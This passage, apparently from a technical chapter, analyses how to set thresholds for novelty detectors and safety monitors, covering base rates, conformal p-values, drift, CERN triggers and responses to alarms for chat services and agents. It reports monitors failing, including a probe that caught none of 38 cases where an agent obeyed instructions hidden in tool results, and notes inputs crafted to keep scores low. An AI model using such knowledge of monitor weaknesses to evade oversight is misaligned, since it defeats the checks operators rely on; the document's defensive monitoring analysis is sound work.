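Premise 4 requires a threshold that catches enough failures with few false alarms, and premise 5 requires a response that still helps. Whether a false positive rate of 1% is low enough depends on how rare the failures are, how often the detector runs and what happens after an alarm.

### Rare failures in heavy traffic

Suppose a chat service handles 10 million conversations a day, and 100 of them contain the kind of harm its operator wants to catch. The operator installs the best monitor from the MOOD comparison, a guard model with two novelty scores, which had a recall of 45.7% at a false positive rate of 1%. Each day the monitor will raise about 46 true alarms and 100,000 false ones, so roughly one alarm in 2,200 is real. At one minute per alarm, checking them all would take more than 200 people working eight-hour days.

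Better recall would hardly help, because a monitor that caught all 100 harmful conversations would still raise 100,000 false alarms. For half of the alarms to be real at the present recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 220,000, and a threshold that strict would also lower the recall. The estimate of 100,000 is optimistic, because MOOD measured the 1% false positive rate on conversations like those in its training data.

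*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this argument about software that looks for break-ins on a computer network. Its example is a small site whose computers write a million log records a day. Two attempted intrusions a day leave traces in ten records each, so 20 records in a million are suspicious. If the detector catches all 20 and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of the suspicious records, the share falls to 58%. If it wrongly flags one harmless record in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are real, even if it catches all 20 suspicious records.

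Axelsson acknowledged that the frequencies were assumptions, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on their exact values. When nearly all events are harmless, the false positive rate largely determines how likely an alarm is to be real. Axelsson also expected that if most alarms were false, the security officer would learn to ignore all of them, even at a site with few enough alarms to investigate every one.

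*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the resulting dilemma. Acting on every alarm is expensive, while ignoring alarms makes the detector useless.

### An autoencoder and a packet count

When failures are rare, a detector must raise very few false alarms, so its performance at the strictest thresholds matters most. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) tests this performance for Kitsune, a network intrusion detector. Kitsune computes 115 features for each packet and passes them to 12 autoencoders. A final autoencoder combines their outputs into an anomaly score.

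The test data recorded 119 minutes of traffic on a Wi-Fi network with three PCs and nine smart devices, during which the Mirai malware infected the network. For comparison, the team used a method that needs no neural network. It counts the packets in a ten-second window and raises an alarm if the count is unusually low or high. The limits come from the quartiles $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ of the counts in clean traffic:

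$$Q_1-1.5\,(Q_3-Q_1)\quad\text{and}\quad Q_3+1.5\,(Q_3-Q_1)$$

| Detector | AUROC | Recall at 0.1% false positives | Recall with no false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune | 0.968 | 88.2% | 87.3% |
| Packet count | 0.998 | 99.6% | 99.6% |

The packet count did better because the attack was conspicuous. Traffic volume changed sharply when the attack began at 74 minutes, and all harmless activity seems to have stopped at the same moment. The comparison shows that high recall at a strict threshold can reflect an easy test, which an engineer can check for with little effort by running a simple baseline on the same data. The team stresses that the result does not show that a packet count would catch Mirai on a real network, or that Kitsune would miss other attacks. In real traffic, the attack would probably account for a tiny fraction of the packets.

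### Repeated checks within one task

An agent gives a tripwire many chances to raise a false alarm. If each step of a harmless task has a probability $p$ of a false alarm and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ steps is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each step has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a 200-step run has an 87% chance of at least one. A tripwire that stopped the agent at every alarm would interrupt most long tasks. Keeping the chance of a false alarm to 1% for the whole run requires a rate of about 0.005% per step.

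Steps in one run are seldom independent, since a strange file may stay on the agent's screen for 20 steps. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that without assuming independence, the false alarm rate per run could be anywhere from $p$ to $np$ (or 100%, if that is lower). In the example, that range is 1% to 100%. The stricter setting of 0.005% per step keeps the rate per run at or below 1% even if the steps are not independent, because 200 times 0.005% is 1%.

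Engineers can avoid the question by calibrating on whole runs. They record the highest score in each of many harmless runs and set the threshold from those maxima, which already reflect any dependence between steps. Gao gives the minimum number of independent harmless runs, $m$, needed to be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is at most $\alpha$:

$$m\ge\frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

This gives 59 runs for a 5% limit and 299 for a 1% limit. With so few runs, the threshold has to be the highest score among them, and the calculation does not estimate how many failures will exceed it.

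Gao's experiments used probes on a language model's activations, trained on labelled examples, but the difficulty of setting a threshold applies to any score that uses one. In one test, attackers had hidden instructions in the result of a tool call, and the probe had to predict whether the agent would carry them out. Each case included ten attempts. The probe had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold meant to raise false alarms in 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. Two monitors with thresholds meant to raise false alarms in 10% of cases raised them in 18.7% and 20.0%. Gao labels the evidence insufficient because the plan called for at least 40 positive cases, but a shortage of two cases is unlikely to explain a result of zero out of 38.

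### Thresholds with a guarantee

Taking the 99th percentile of held-out scores gives a false positive rate of roughly 1%. Conformal methods turn "roughly" into a guarantee. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, compare a new input's score $s(x)$ with the scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$ of $n$ normal inputs that played no part in training. If higher scores are stranger, the p-value is

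$$p(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i:\ s_i\ge s(x)\}}{n+1},$$

where $\#$ means "the number of". Suppose an engineer has 999 calibration conversations, and four of them score at least as high as a new one. The new conversation's p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005, so a tripwire that sounds at 0.01 or below will flag it.

The guarantee comes from the same ranking argument as the robot threshold set from 19 successful runs. A new normal conversation has a 1% chance of ranking in the top ten of all 1,000. This holds for any score, including a reconstruction error or a likelihood, whatever the shape of its distribution.

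Conformal anomaly detection requires the data to be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of the calibration inputs and the new one is equally likely. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes this as symmetry, in which no input has a special position. Last month's conversations and today's are exchangeable only if nothing relevant has changed between them.

With $n$ calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so a 1% threshold needs at least 99 inputs. The chat service's target of one false alarm in 220,000 conversations would need about 220,000 calibration conversations known to be harmless.

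Bates and colleagues emphasise that the guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets an engineer might have collected, while a company has only one. With 999 calibration conversations and a 1% threshold, the true false alarm rate will exceed 1.5% for about 7% of companies, and later traffic will not average this out. Bates and colleagues therefore offer stricter p-values that hold for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 95%, but these reduce recall.

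No version of the guarantee covers recall. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) points out that controlling a safety monitor's false positives does not limit the share of unsafe cases it misses. With a threshold set for 1% false alarms, a random novelty score would satisfy the guarantee but detect only 1% of novel inputs.

In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) measured how much recall is lost when a conformal threshold is used to guarantee a limit on false positives. Three language models rated how likely each email was to be phishing. With Claude Sonnet 4, which returned only 11 different scores, an ordinary threshold meant to give 1% false positives gave 4.0%. The conformal threshold lowered this to 0.8% but also lowered recall from 93.8% to 87.5%. With GPT-4o, it lowered false positives from 1.5% to 0.1% and recall from 88.7% to 56.4%, and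 Bista and colleagues would not deploy that combination. The models were used as classifiers, but the same tradeoff would apply to a novelty score.

A guaranteed false alarm rate may still be too high for the staff who answer the alarms. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) sets a conformal threshold on reconstruction error to detect attacks. At one reading every ten seconds, this threshold would produce a false alarm about every three hours. One detector would therefore raise about eight false alarms a day, and a site with 100 detectors would have about 800.

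### When normal data drift

Exchangeability fails as soon as normal data change. Bista and colleagues show that if the old and new normal data differ by $\varepsilon$ in total variation (the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions assign to any event), the false alarm rate is at most $\alpha+\varepsilon$. When they calibrated a BERT classifier on normal email from one collection and tested it on normal email from another, the false positive rate was 2.1% instead of 1%. Total variation between such different collections is probably large, so the bound guaranteed almost nothing here, and the false positive rate could have been much higher.

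*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examines eight supply-chain classification tasks through the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. In each task, conformal prediction was meant to guarantee how often a set of predicted labels would include the correct one. This rate fell by less than 1% for some tasks and by more than 70% for others. Standard tests detected a change in the data in all eight tasks, but their readings hardly correlated with how far the rate fell.

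Engineers can also look for drift in the p-values, which should be spread evenly between 0 and 1 while the data remain exchangeable. But *Conformal Blindness* (2026) proves that the p-values can stay evenly spread even when the data change drastically, so an even spread is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

Some drift is fast and predictable. At CERN, the beams lose protons over the hours of a run, so fewer collisions overlap and the recorded energies fall. Emami, Tosciri and colleagues (2026) propose a controller that adjusts the thresholds in real time to keep the rate of selected events steady. They tested it on simulations and on recorded data from 2016 in *Towards a Self-Driving Trigger at the LHC*.

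This would keep reviewers' workload constant in other settings too, but it could hide the abnormal behaviour that a tripwire is meant to detect. If a software fault made a tenth of an assistant's answers abnormal, the controller would raise the threshold until the alarm rate returned to normal. Operators using such a controller should therefore treat a sudden change in the threshold as an alarm.

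### A fixed alarm budget at CERN

The anomaly trigger at the CMS experiment is a working novelty detector with a very low alarm rate. The experiment's first-stage filter has four microseconds to decide whether to keep each collision, and it keeps about 100,000 of the 40 million that occur each second. A second stage reduces these to about 1,000 for full storage (Gandrakota, 2024, *Real-time Anomaly Detection at the L1 Trigger of CMS Experiment*).

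AXOL1TL, one of the two anomaly detectors in the first stage, is a variational autoencoder. Its inputs describe up to ten jets of particles, four muons, four electrons or photons, and the apparent missing momentum. In 2024 the hardware ran only the encoder, which halved the size of the network. The score was the sum of the squares of the eight means in the code, so it measured how far the code was from the centre of the latent space.

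The team set the thresholds to meet target event rates. *Anomaly Detection in the CMS L1 Trigger with AXOL1TL* (Quinnan, 2025) lists five thresholds, with targets from 1,000 events a second down to 10. The loosest were used only for monitoring. The system stored events above the nominal (or "medium") threshold in reduced form and those above the strictest threshold in full. The nominal threshold selected about 1,500 events a second in total, or about one collision in 27,000. The actual totals were higher than the targets, so the targets probably count only events that no other trigger selected.

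The 2024 results appear in the CMS Collaboration's *Unsupervised anomaly detection for real-time data acquisition in the CMS experiment* (2026):

| AXOL1TL threshold | Events selected | Selected by no other trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 4.22 billion | 738 million (17%) |
| Tight | 2.62 billion | 318 million (12%) |
| Very tight | 948 million | 48 million (5%) |

With a stricter threshold, most of the remaining events were ones that the conventional triggers would have kept anyway, because the most anomalous collisions tend to be energetic and produce many particles. Something similar could happen on a chat service if its guard model already flags the strangest conversations. An operator should therefore count the failures that only the novelty score catches.

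The CMS Collaboration says these rate-controlled thresholds make live use viable. It also warns that changes in the beam or the detector shift the scores, so the models need continuous monitoring and periodic retraining. Giacalone reports that the first stage of the ATLAS anomaly trigger selects only one event a second, against a target of 500.

Physicists can tolerate alarms that individually mean very little. They draw conclusions from statistics over large samples, so nobody has to examine each event, and a false alarm only takes up some storage. According to Vami, events that only the anomaly triggers selected made up less than 1% of the first stage's output. Missing an interesting event is worse than a false alarm, because rejected data are lost permanently. A chat service that has to respond to each alarm separately has neither of these reasons to tolerate so many false alarms.

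### Choosing a response

The response determines what a false alarm costs, and therefore how many an operator can accept:

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | When it can help |
|---|---|---|
| Log the case | Storage and some loss of privacy | Afterwards, in finding patterns and repairing the system |
| Run a costlier check | Computing time and a short delay | Before the answer or action, if the check is fast enough |
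| Ask a person | Staff time and a longer delay | Before any action that can wait |
| Fall back to a safer mode | Slower or more limited service | At once, if a safer mode exists |
| Block | A refused request or abandoned task | At once, if stopping is itself safe |

If only one alarm in 2,200 is real, a response is worthwhile only if it prevents about 2,200 times as much harm when the alarm is real as it causes when the alarm is false. If blocking a harmless conversation wastes ten minutes of someone's time, blocking a harmful one must prevent harm equivalent to about 365 wasted hours. Blocking a serious attack may prevent that much harm, but blocking a rude answer doesn't. Logging a conversation is far easier to justify, but it can't protect the person in that conversation.

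The best next step after an alarm is often a check that uses more compute. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) finds that a single calibrated threshold is a simple and effective monitor, though its performance is limited by the quality of the underlying signal, and suggests targeted checks after an alarm. Suppose a stronger model rereads the 100,046 flagged conversations with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. About 41 true alarms and 1,000 false ones remain, so about one in 25 is real, and the stronger model has read only 1% of the traffic. These figures assume that the two stages' errors are independent, but a conversation odd enough to get a misleading novelty score may also mislead the second model. The check also cannot catch the 54 harmful conversations that raised no alarm.

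Operators can also restrict the tripwire to risky actions. In another invented example, 50,000 of the 10 million conversations involve a payment to a new recipient, and these include 50 of the 100 harmful ones. The same monitor would raise about 23 true alarms and 500 false ones a day. A bank could hold those payments until a person has looked at them, a delay that most customers would accept. The other 50 harmful conversations would need a different protection.

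A system can use one score to trigger different responses at different thresholds. Bista and colleagues clear an email automatically if its p-value is above 0.10, send it to an analyst at 0.10 or below, escalate it to a specialist at 0.01 and block it at 0.005. They require that staff can reverse the block. The guarantee limits the share of legitimate email that falls at or below each threshold, so at most 10% should be sent to staff or blocked. On the chat service, the same thresholds could send a million harmless conversations a day to staff or to the automatic block, so an operator has to recalculate them for its own traffic.

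Premise 5 also depends on speed. At CMS the networks produce a score in 50 to 80 nanoseconds, well within the time allowed for the decision. Richter and Roy's robot could switch at once to slower driving. A person who reviews a conversation the next morning can close an account or report a fault, but by then the user has read the answer. For an agent, a check is most useful just before an irreversible step.

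### Adding harmless alarms to the reference data

Adding harmless inputs that triggered alarms to the reference data, like the 20 Swahili examples in MOOD, cuts false alarms but also makes the detector less likely to flag similar inputs, including harmful requests in Swahili. The monitor's average recall did not fall after the change, but none of MOOD's seven sets of failures was designed to test harmful conversations in Swahili, so this is weak evidence that the monitor would still catch them.

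Each addition to the set of accepted inputs removes some false alarms but also widens the range of inputs that pass without an alarm. After a year of additions, the detector may accept many inputs that its engineers would once have wanted to examine. They can measure this effect by keeping a fixed set of known failures, including some in each newly accepted category, and testing the detector's recall on it after every update.

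The threshold can instead vary with some known property of the input. In one CMS search for new particles, collisions with a high mass would have seemed anomalous just because they were rare. The team therefore trained a second network to set a separate threshold for each mass, as Vami describes. An assistant could likewise have a threshold for each language, so that only the strangest 1% of harmless Swahili conversations raised an alarm. A conformal threshold of 1% needs at least 99 harmless examples in each language, and preferably many more.

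Updates also affect the guarantee. Bista and colleagues advise freezing the detector after every change and then calibrating it on fresh normal data that it was not trained on. They add that some confirmed normal cases come from analysts' reviews and others from inputs that the system cleared automatically, so they are not a random sample of normal traffic.

People can also design inputs to keep a novelty score low. In 1999, Axelsson expected attackers to increasingly target detectors.

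### Current practice for language models

Guard models are a more established safeguard for language models than novelty detection. Feng and colleagues write that developers often deploy them, and cite Llama Guard, ShieldGemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and the constitutional classifiers that block jailbreaks. In May 2026, Feng and colleagues proposed adding novelty detection to such monitoring, which suggests it was not yet standard practice, though some developers may already use it internally.
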